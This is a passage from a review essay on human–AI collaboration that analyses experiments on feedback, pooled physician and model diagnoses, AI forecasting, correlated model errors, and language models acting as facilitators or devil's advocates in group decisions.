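To learn when to trust an AI, people need to find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were given the correct answers as they went along in only 10. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and 30 cases. Berger and colleagues argue that such experiments underestimate what people and AI could achieve together.

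Their argument about the design of the experiments is convincing, but their evidence that feedback raises synergy is weaker. Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, was 2.36 in favour of feedback making a difference, which is weak evidence by the usual conventions.

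The result was much stronger for experiments in which the AI explained its answers. Synergy was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback and 0.30 with both, and the Bayes factor for a difference was 21. This makes sense, since an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive unless people learn to check it. But only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and the supplement to the paper's December 2025 version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, lists four papers that could have supplied them. The counts also need checking, because Berger and colleagues' figures imply 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the preprint of the original meta-analysis lists 142.

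None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the papers that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or better-matched partners. When Berger and colleagues added other features to their model one at a time, the estimate for feedback stayed positive, but ten papers are too few to separate several influences. The published title is more cautiously worded than the 2025 one, and Berger and colleagues now call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

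In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate models 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, the inaccurate models persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%.

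This supports the first step in Berger and colleagues' argument, that people need feedback to place their trust well. Jones and colleagues did not measure synergy, so this does not show that feedback produces it. People can also detect a model that is always wrong much more easily than one that is wrong on every fourth case. In many workplaces, people can't get prompt feedback. The lung panel soon learns the result of each biopsy it orders, but it may wait years to learn whether it was right to send a patient home.

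### From one person to a group

Most of these experiments pair one person with one AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed results per person, so their score for people without AI is an average over individuals. A group without AI may beat that average. In the fake-review experiment, 25 people worked without the AI. If each had been right 55% of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority vote among them would have been right on about 69% of the reviews, the same as the average person achieved with the AI's help. Real people's errors overlap, so the vote would probably have gained less, but how much less can't be calculated from the average score.

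Average scores with the AI also can't show whether people who saw the same advice began to make the same mistakes, which pooling their answers would not cancel out. Berger and colleagues ask researchers to share each participant's answer to each case so that others can study how people learn. Researchers could use the same data to compare the pooled answers of people who had the AI's help with the pooled answers of people who didn't.

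## Experiments that pool the separate judgments of people and AI systems

A group can keep its members' answers separate from the AI's and combine them all by a fixed rule. This has improved accuracy in experiments on diagnosis and forecasting, mostly when neither the people nor the AI systems were much more accurate than the other. When everyone consults the same AI before answering, individual answers usually become more accurate, but the group's combined answer may not.

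### Doctors and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors test themselves on a patient's symptoms, records and test results. On the platform, 3,669 physicians, more than half of them still in training, had submitted 40,762 answers to 2,133 cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses, in order. Physicians could also give a ranked list.

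After translating all the answers into one standard medical vocabulary, the researchers gave one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight for the physician or model that produced the list, then added up the points for each diagnosis. Suppose one physician suggests sarcoidosis and then tuberculosis, another suggests only tuberculosis, and a model suggests lymphoma and then tuberculosis. With equal weights, tuberculosis wins with two points, although only one of the three lists put it first.

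The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. A model's weight rose whenever it was right, and rose more if the others in its group were wrong. The physicians shared one weight because many had answered too few cases to have their own.

| Who answered | Cases where the correct diagnosis was missing from the list |
|---|---|
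| One physician | 49% |
| One language model | 34% to 54%, depending on the model |
| Five physicians, pooled | 22% |

Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. Adding a single physician to any of the five models also improved accuracy, although four of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

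Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different errors, and their figures support this. The figures imply that the best model and a single physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases. That share would have been 34% if the physician had never been right when the model was wrong, and 17% if their misses had been unrelated. Five pooled physicians and the best model both missed it in only about 15% of cases. Two models also chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. Pooling a mixed group therefore spread the points for wrong answers over more diagnoses, which helped the correct one rank higher.

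The gain would probably be smaller in a hospital. The platform's editors may have picked cases for their teaching value, leaving out many common and very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound. A hospital may also lack the record of past answers needed to set weights, though equal weights generally worked too. A more serious problem is that better models gained less from adding physicians, and today's models are much better than those in the study.

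### One clinician and one AI

Most systems leave the final decision to a person instead of a formula. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of a compromise with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either. Working with the AI clearly improved clinicians' scores, but there was no sign that the combination did better than the AI alone.

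Just giving doctors access to a model may achieve less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases each. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The two trials also differed in ways other than how clinicians used the AI, so comparing them can't show that the written synthesis caused the larger gain.

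Both trials also tested clinicians individually, so neither shows whether a panel of doctors would have had more to add.

### Forecasting by people, machines and both

Forecasting is a good test of judgment because nobody can look up the answer in advance. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) compared the pooled forecasts of several language models with those of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. When the researchers showed two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the median human forecast, the models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. However, a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the models' revised forecasts.

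An AI system can also improve a crowd's forecasts when the crowd is more accurate than the system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system was less accurate than the consensus price on heavily traded prediction markets, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. So the system must have contributed something that the traders had missed or underweighted.

AI forecasters have since improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots in each of the four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, though one of those leads was not statistically significant. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters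 on ForecastBench*, which gives results from the institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the median of the superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

On September 5th an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. A ranking of individual entrants can't show whether the winner would have beaten the human entrants' pooled forecast. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, though its author, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks AI is close to human performance.

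The claim of parity on ForecastBench is also weaker than it sounds. The superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024, so the institute uses statistical estimates of how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that no longer changes. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. In addition, failing to find a difference between two forecasters doesn't establish that they are equally good.

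Beating a human crowd is harder. ForecastBench draws some of its questions from prediction platforms and gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, by August, 442 entrants had done worse than they would have by copying that price. No entrant had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price is no longer a purely human benchmark, however, because AI use is spreading rapidly on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

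Some people working with a model may match the market. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) used Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. People working alone averaged 14.7, four models between 4.6 and 7.1, and the market 3.5. Among people who worked with a model, those the paper calls "cyborgs" matched or beat the market, while those it calls "automators" and "validators" did not come close. The cyborgs were more intellectually humble, meaning readier to accept that they might be wrong, but general cognitive ability did not predict people's accuracy with a model. The cyborgs differed from the others before they made a forecast, so the result doesn't show that other people could learn to do the same.

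### One adviser for a whole crowd

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues examined what happens when forecasters share an adviser. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the value of the rouble and the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened). The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

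The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. The crowd's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

| | Weak model | Superforecasting adviser | Biased adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd's error, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average person's error, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
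| Crowd's error, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both advisers clearly helped individuals, but the results for the crowd depend on one question about the computing power of the bitcoin network. Many people seem to have confused this with bitcoin's price and answered far too low, so the biased adviser happened to help by pushing forecasts upwards. On the other five questions, people with the biased adviser were individually about 30% more accurate than the control group, but their crowd's error was nearly double that of the control crowd.

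The theory of correlated errors predicts this pattern. When the researchers asked the biased adviser for its own forecasts, all six were too high, so consulting it could correct one person's wild guess while still pushing the crowd's forecasts upwards. The superforecasting adviser did not harm the crowd's accuracy and may have improved it slightly.

Schoenegger and colleagues removed the bitcoin question only after seeing the data, and concluded that the effect on the crowd was unclear, which is right given that there were six questions. The control group also had a kind of AI, so the experiment doesn't compare crowds with and without an adviser. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites separate research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the crowd, so the danger isn't limited to one poorly understood question about bitcoin.

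Similar answers can matter even when none of them is wrong. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), people wrote short stories online, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike than the ones people wrote unaided.

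Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, similar to the one facing the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring market. Whether the loss of variety matters depends on what the group does with the ideas. For example, it matters when ten colleagues are looking for one new product, but not when ten people are writing birthday messages. The similarity of the stories shows that the range of ideas narrowed, but not that the best idea in the pool was worse.

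### Whether a second model is a second opinion

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes, so giving each member of a group a different model may not give them independent advice. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

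*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but a law firm would need questions with known answers to find out which model that was.

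A model's confidence may not reveal the mistakes it shares with other models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies answered 46 graduate-level science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. When the OpenAI model and an Anthropic model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The comparison was small and exploratory, and faulty questions may explain some of the agreement. If the answer key is wrong, several good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

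Choosing models for their differences can still produce a useful crowd. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested combinations of forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Many leading models made highly correlated predictions, so adding more of them helped little. The best combinations mixed accurate models that differed from one another, and Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less like the others'.

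The evidence on open-ended answers is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time, and reported that they fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the responses and found one dominant metaphor alongside many less common ones. It also criticised the original comparison with answers to unrelated requests, since any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% exceeded the original paper's threshold for similarity. The 2026 paper leaves open whether a hivemind exists, but it found that changing the instructions reliably made models' answers more varied, so a group that wants variety can ask for it.

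### Whether people become superfluous

If pooling the judgments of people and models helps only while their abilities are fairly close, human contributions may eventually stop adding accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where for about ten years a person could help a computer play better, until computers became so strong that human help no longer mattered.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, reports a similar result in business forecasting. AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors compared 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and predicted which would raise more. The human rankings correlated with the final results at between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model's ranking reached 0.74. Neither crowds nor teams of people and AI beat that model. The correlations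 are imprecise because there were only 30 projects, but the gap is large.

A simple calculation shows when a weaker judge still helps. Treat the two rankings as scores and combine them in a weighted average. If the person's correlation with the outcome is h, the model's is m, and the correlation between their scores is r, the person deserves some positive weight whenever

h > r × m

If a person's judgments have a correlation of h = 0.45 with the outcome and a model's have a correlation of m = 0.74, the person's judgments add useful information as long as their correlation with the model's, r, is below about 0.61. At r = 0.4 the person can therefore still improve on the model, but an equal-weight average would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the outcome, lower than the model's 0.74. The best possible weights would raise it to only 0.76, and the group would need a good record of past cases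 to find them.

One reply is that people have private information. Zöller and Csaszar could not test this in their experiments because they gave people and models the same descriptions. The lung panel's chest physician knows about the asbestos, so she can improve on a much better diagnostician who doesn't. This advantage could shrink as AI companies obtain more data. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, already supplies its AI with paywalled datasets. And if the physician types the fact about the asbestos into the AI system, the panel still benefits from her knowledge but may no longer need her diagnosis.

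People may also make different errors from AI systems. This reply has the best support because it explains the gains in Zöller's mixed groups, but those groups used models that are now old. Developers could try to preserve the advantage by deliberately making models differ from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* describes prompts that tell a model to predict whether human forecasts will be too high or too low, then adjust its own forecast in the opposite direction. Such a forecast might improve an average, but it could badly mislead anyone who relied on it alone.

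Another reply is that a decision takes more than accurate prediction. Csaszar's models predicted how much money each project would raise, not whether the project deserved it. A doctor may accept an AI's estimate of a patient's chance of surviving an operation and still need to ask whether the patient wants to take that chance. On this view, people choose the goals, but they may no longer improve the prediction. They may still be needed, though, for some predictions about how to achieve those goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that strong results on ordinary questions have yet to carry over to conditional ones, such as how a policy would change crime rates if a government adopted it.

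The data show that adding a person does not always make a good model more accurate. People may still be useful in forecasting, where the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people and the market price remains hard to beat. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. The company sells superforecasts, but the argument is plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Averaging them with the best systems' forecasts on the same questions would show whether the superforecasters still improve accuracy.

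## Experiments with AI systems that facilitate a group's discussion

Pooling people's separate answers can't reveal a fact that nobody mentions, such as the asbestos that only the lung panel's chest physician knows about. A facilitator is meant to draw such facts out. Two randomized experiments have tested language models as facilitators for groups whose members each held part of the evidence, with opposite results on whether the groups made better decisions.

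### The hidden profile

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups of five to choose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event like the Olympics. There were ten facts about each city, some good (friendly residents), some bad (high humidity) and some neutral. If each good fact counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0.

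Each member received 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, and the researchers distributed them so that Myloria looked best to everyone. The members went by the names of colours.

| City | Score on all 30 facts | Blue's facts | Orange's facts | Green's, Pink's and Red's facts (each) | Average of the five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldoron | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Myloria | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Cragnio | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

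This is a hidden profile, a kind of task that psychologists have used since the 1980s. If the members vote on what they know, Myloria wins by five votes to none. Adding voters doesn't help, because every voter starts out wrong. Averaging the members' scores is worse, since it puts the best city last. The average counts a fact five times if all five members know it, but only once if one member does. The group has to add up the facts, counting each one once, so somebody has to say them aloud.

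Groups tend not to do this. Members dwell on what everyone already knows, and they are more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Quiet members may not mention any facts.

### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people online and ran 281 groups, which each talked by text chat for ten minutes. They randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help. Others saw a single message at the start, reminding them that they might have different information and encouraging them to share it. A third set had a human facilitator, who was a sixth participant and not a trained professional. The last set had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as the facilitator, and it posted a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever someone addressed it.

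The human and AI facilitators got the same core instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to tally the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Neither the opening message nor the human facilitator reliably increased the number. The AI seems to have drawn out more facts by calling on quiet people, as 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups without help. Some participants welcomed the prompting, but others found it uncomfortable, and one complained that it "singled me out".

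The groups' decisions did not improve.

| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Would have chosen Eldoron by counting the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

In both rows, the differences between conditions are small enough to be due to chance. In 63% of the groups with the AI facilitator, the facts that came up were enough to put Eldoron ahead, but only 23% of all groups in that condition chose that city.

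One explanation is that people stuck with their first favourite. A group's choice between Myloria and Eldoron depended much more on what members had said about Myloria than on what they had said about Eldoron, though this correlation can't show why. Another is that some members disagreed with the researchers' scoring. Someone could reasonably think humidity matters more than friendly residents. Alsobay and colleagues checked the scoring in advance by asking 119 other people to rate the facts, and most of the ratings came out as intended. They also cite a review of 24 hidden-profile studies, in which groups chose correctly much more often if every member had all the facts from the start. Both points favour the first explanation, but some members may still have honestly disagreed with the scoring.

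With 70 groups in each of these two conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the AI facilitator's effect runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The sample is therefore large enough to count against a benefit as large as the next experiment reports, though a modest one is possible.

### Intervening only when the discussion needs it

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which they had to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and citations, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All members had to pass a test on this rule before they started.

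Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member privately saw two more. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings in all, while B and C had three each. On the private sheets, A led for one member, B for another and C for the third, so a vote at the start would have been a three-way tie.

The facilitator used OpenAI's GPT-5 in two stages. Whenever a member posted something, the model read the conversation and gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of three possible interventions:

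- a summary of the facts so far, which scored higher when several topics were running in parallel or people asked what they had covered
- a nudge to contribute, which scored higher when someone had said little or had named no specific attribute
- a devil's-advocate message in favour of another candidate, which scored higher when everyone had agreed quickly and raised no objections

The system lowered an intervention's score if the facilitator had made one of the same kind within the last few messages, to avoid repetition. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that intervention as a message of fewer than 75 words. If anyone posted while it was writing, the system discarded the message and started again.

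A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had a facilitator that messaged them privately. In the rest, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%), and in 26 of the 46 groups with each kind of facilitator (56.5%). A difference this large between the facilitated and unfacilitated groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009).

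Groups did equally well with the private and shared versions, but their discussions differed. Groups without a facilitator brought up an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate. Groups with the shared facilitator brought up 2.3, a significant increase. Groups with private facilitators brought up 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they spent about half as much time repeating facts that everybody had. People preferred the shared version on nearly every survey question, and some users of the private one disliked not knowing what it was telling the others.

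As Córdova and colleagues stress, the facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer, but its instructions helped it in two other ways. First, they listed which attributes each member privately held, so the shared version could direct questions about funding or mentorship to the right person. (The private version had this information only for its own user.) The lung panel's facilitator would have no such list, and so would have little reason to ask about asbestos. Second, the instructions told the model to summarise the discussion by counting each candidate's exceptional ratings. The best candidate was defined as the one with the most, so once members had supplied the facts, writing the summary came close to working out the answer.

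### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in many ways besides the timing of the messages.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | five | three |
| Members whose own facts favoured the best option | none | one |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | every 90 seconds, and on request | when a score passed 70 |
| Type of message | requests for facts, lists of pros and cons | summary, nudge or devil's advocate |
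| Best option | highest score on the researchers' count of good and bad facts | most exceptional ratings, a rule that members knew |
| Pay | flat $3.75 | $2.80, plus $1.50 each if all three chose correctly |
| Group counted as correct | a majority reported the best city as the group's decision | all three members chose the best candidate |
| Correct without and with AI | 31% and 23% | 33% and 57% |

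Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator succeeded because it dealt with information overload, silence and early agreement separately, and intervened only when needed. This may be right, but neither experiment varied the timing or the type of message while holding the rest constant. Their groups also had an easier task. One member began with the right candidate and the others only had to agree with her, whereas in the three-city task all five members had to abandon their first choice.

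Of the three types of message, nudges are unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. Only 22% of people with a private facilitator received one, compared with 59% of those with the shared facilitator, yet the two versions produced the same number of correct groups. Nearly everyone in the facilitated groups saw a summary. An experiment that gave some groups only summaries could show how much of the gain comes from keeping a tally.

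Both experiments also excluded any group in which someone sent no messages. Drawing out a silent member could matter most in these groups, so the results may understate the effect nudging can have in an ordinary meeting. Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 groups in total, about a quarter of those that would otherwise have counted, mostly because someone didn't cast a final vote. If facilitation changed which groups finished, the exclusions could account for some of the difference between conditions.

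### More accurate, or only more agreed

A group of three counted as successful only if every member chose the best candidate, so a group with two correct members scored the same as a group with none. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by getting members to agree, without improving their judgment. Facilitated groups did send nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice.

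Córdova and colleagues report how much facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote, and the number of groups in each category follows from those odds.

| Outcome, out of 46 groups | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |
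| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were right about as often with a facilitator as without one. If unanimous groups with a facilitator had been right 65% of the time, the same rate as those without one, 53% of all facilitated groups would still have counted as successes. More frequent agreement therefore accounts for about 21 of the 24 percentage points gained.

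This doesn't mean that the facilitator merely talked people into agreeing. Groups that agree without help may have had an easier discussion, and bringing groups with harder discussions up to the same accuracy would be an achievement. For every 46 groups, facilitation added 11 correct agreements and three or four wrong ones. If it had made two members give in to a randomly chosen third, about two-thirds of the added agreements would have been wrong.

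But some of the divided groups probably had two members who were already right, and a majority vote would have counted those groups as correct. The gain under majority voting depends on how common such groups were. If half of the divided groups in every condition had a correct majority, the success rate would have been about 58% without a facilitator and 66% with one, a gain of 8 points instead of 24. If the share was a third, the gain would be about 13 points, and if it was three-quarters, there would be no gain. Three-quarters seems too high, since even unanimous groups were right less often than that, so the gain is most likely real but much smaller than 24 points. The researchers recorded every member's vote and could settle the question by publishing the majority results.

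On this reading, the two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Alsobay and colleagues asked each member to report the group's decision, and in 254 of the 281 groups all five members gave the same answer, so their facilitator could hardly increase agreement. It could raise the success rate only by leading groups to better choices, which it failed to do.

Unanimous mistakes also matter more than the success rate suggests. When a panel is divided, the hospital can see that the case is uncertain and ask for another opinion, but it gets no such warning when the panel agrees on the wrong answer. Unanimous mistakes occurred in 17% of groups without a facilitator and 25% of groups with one, though that increase could easily be chance.

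It is also unclear how many members understood why their group's choice was right. Córdova and colleagues worked out who could have identified the best candidate from their own sheet and the facts others had named. In some groups, at most one person could have done so. Among these groups, 6 of the 28 without a facilitator chose correctly, compared with 25 of the 56 with one. The other members may have sensibly trusted the one who knew, or picked up on remarks such as "A has the most exceptionals", which the researchers didn't count because they name no particular fact. The numbers are small, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory. Still, it suggests that some of the improvement came from members accepting a good answer without having the full case for it.

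### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is about to accept, unlike an AI member that argues for its own view. Groups have long assigned this role to a member, with mixed success. People who only pretend to object are less convincing than those who mean it, and they may worry about annoying their colleagues. An AI avoids at least the second problem, because it has no standing in the group to lose.

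Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this idea on groups that also received advice from another AI. They formed 120 groups, mostly of three people, and gave each group the records of eight criminal defendants. The members predicted which defendants would be charged with another crime within two years, and the actual outcomes were already known. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw a prediction from a program called RiskComp and discussed the case with the group. The majority's final view counted as the group's decision.

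The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, it was correct in 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others. A good critic would help a group ignore the program where it was weak and still use its better advice.

The critic was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and it came in four versions. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most of the group had started with, and it either posted three objections at the start or took part in the whole discussion. In the interactive versions, the model checked whether each message gave a reason for the view it was arguing against. If so, it replied with a challenge of one or two sentences.

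Of the four versions tested, only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly raised accuracy compared with groups that had no critic. The increase was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points (p = 0.047). Even if none of the four versions worked, there was roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one would produce a p-value that low. The improvement came mainly on ordinary cases, not on the defendants for whom RiskComp was least reliable. The critic that argued against the group's majority, the traditional job of a devil's advocate, had no clear effect.

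The people who argued with the most successful critic rated their own performance and teamwork lower than people in any other condition did, although their groups were the most accurate. A company that chose between facilitators by asking staff which meetings had gone well might therefore drop the one that helped most. However, when Córdova and colleagues mixed devil's-advocate messages with summaries and nudges, participants rated the discussion about the same in every condition.

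An AI critic can also make dissent easier for people with little power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that the AI's objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But the AI's effect on the group's decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that it was worth the mental effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of helping junior members. An AI that produced its own arguments against the majority improved the atmosphere in the group, whereas one that paraphrased the junior member's messages to keep them anonymous often left people feeling less safe and less satisfied. Making dissenters comfortable is worthwhile, but it doesn't necessarily lead the group to the right decision.

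### Teaching a group to break a problem down

In the three-city experiment, people shared more facts but didn't make better use of them. A facilitator might help more by teaching the group a way to reason, such as collective Fermi estimation, in which the group makes a rough guess at each part of a problem and combines the guesses.

Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres high. They could drop the two extremes and average the others, which gives 350. Or they could ignore their guesses and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with floors of 3.5 metres, which also gives 350. Both answers are close to the true height. But because the first method only combines the original guesses, only the second could have produced a good answer if all four had been far too low.

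*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that people's estimates improved more on questions they discussed in small groups than on questions they answered twice without discussing. Nobody recorded what the groups said, so the reason was unclear. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in text chats with 125 groups of four. Ten people read the conversations and rated how much each group broke the problem down and how much it just combined its members' first guesses.

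The groups' joint estimates were much more accurate than the averages of their members' first guesses. Groups that broke problems down more tended to make smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.20). These groups had not started with better guesses, and groups that talked longer were not reliably more accurate.

To test whether the method causes the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned another 60 groups to watch one of two short videos, which told them either to break the problem down or to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups told to break the problem down were more accurate, but the evidence is weak. The main test gave p = 0.039, while the estimated difference of 0.26 standard deviations has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−0.09 to 0.61). Because every group received one of the two instructions, the difference could also have arisen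 because sharing guesses made groups less accurate, even if breaking the problem down didn't help.

A further experiment taught the method to 160 people, half of whom worked in groups of four and half alone. Afterwards, the people who had worked in groups gave more accurate individual estimates than those who had worked alone. They also used more phrases such as "too much" or "too little" while they worked, which suggests they were correcting each other's intermediate guesses. But a group of four can draw on four people's knowledge, so to show that discussion adds something, the researchers would need to compare each group's answer with the average of four people who had used the method separately. The tests they describe compare individuals.

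In all these experiments, researchers gave the instructions, not an AI, but a language model could probably tell when a group needs them. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues gave five models a definition of the method and asked them to rate the same conversations, and the models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at above 0.7. A facilitator like Córdova's could use such a rating as another score. If the rating showed that a group was merely averaging its guesses, the facilitator could ask the group what the quantity depends on. It could do this without knowing the answer or having a list of who knows what.

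The evidence covers only numerical estimates, where how to combine the parts is fairly obvious. The lung panel could break its decision into the chance that the spot is cancer, the risk of the biopsy and the harm from waiting, but the doctors would still have to decide how much each should count. A facilitator could make sure that they discuss all three and write down what they conclude. Testing whether this leads to better decisions than an ordinary meeting would require cases with known outcomes and a record of each doctor's vote before and after the discussion.

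## Experiments with AI systems as members of the group

Unlike a facilitator, an AI member proposes its own answers. In experiments, AI members have sped up a group's search for ideas and changed how safe people felt speaking up, often without people noticing that a machine had joined. There is less evidence on groups made up mostly of AI systems, and much of it comes from simulations without people.

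### Bots that act at random

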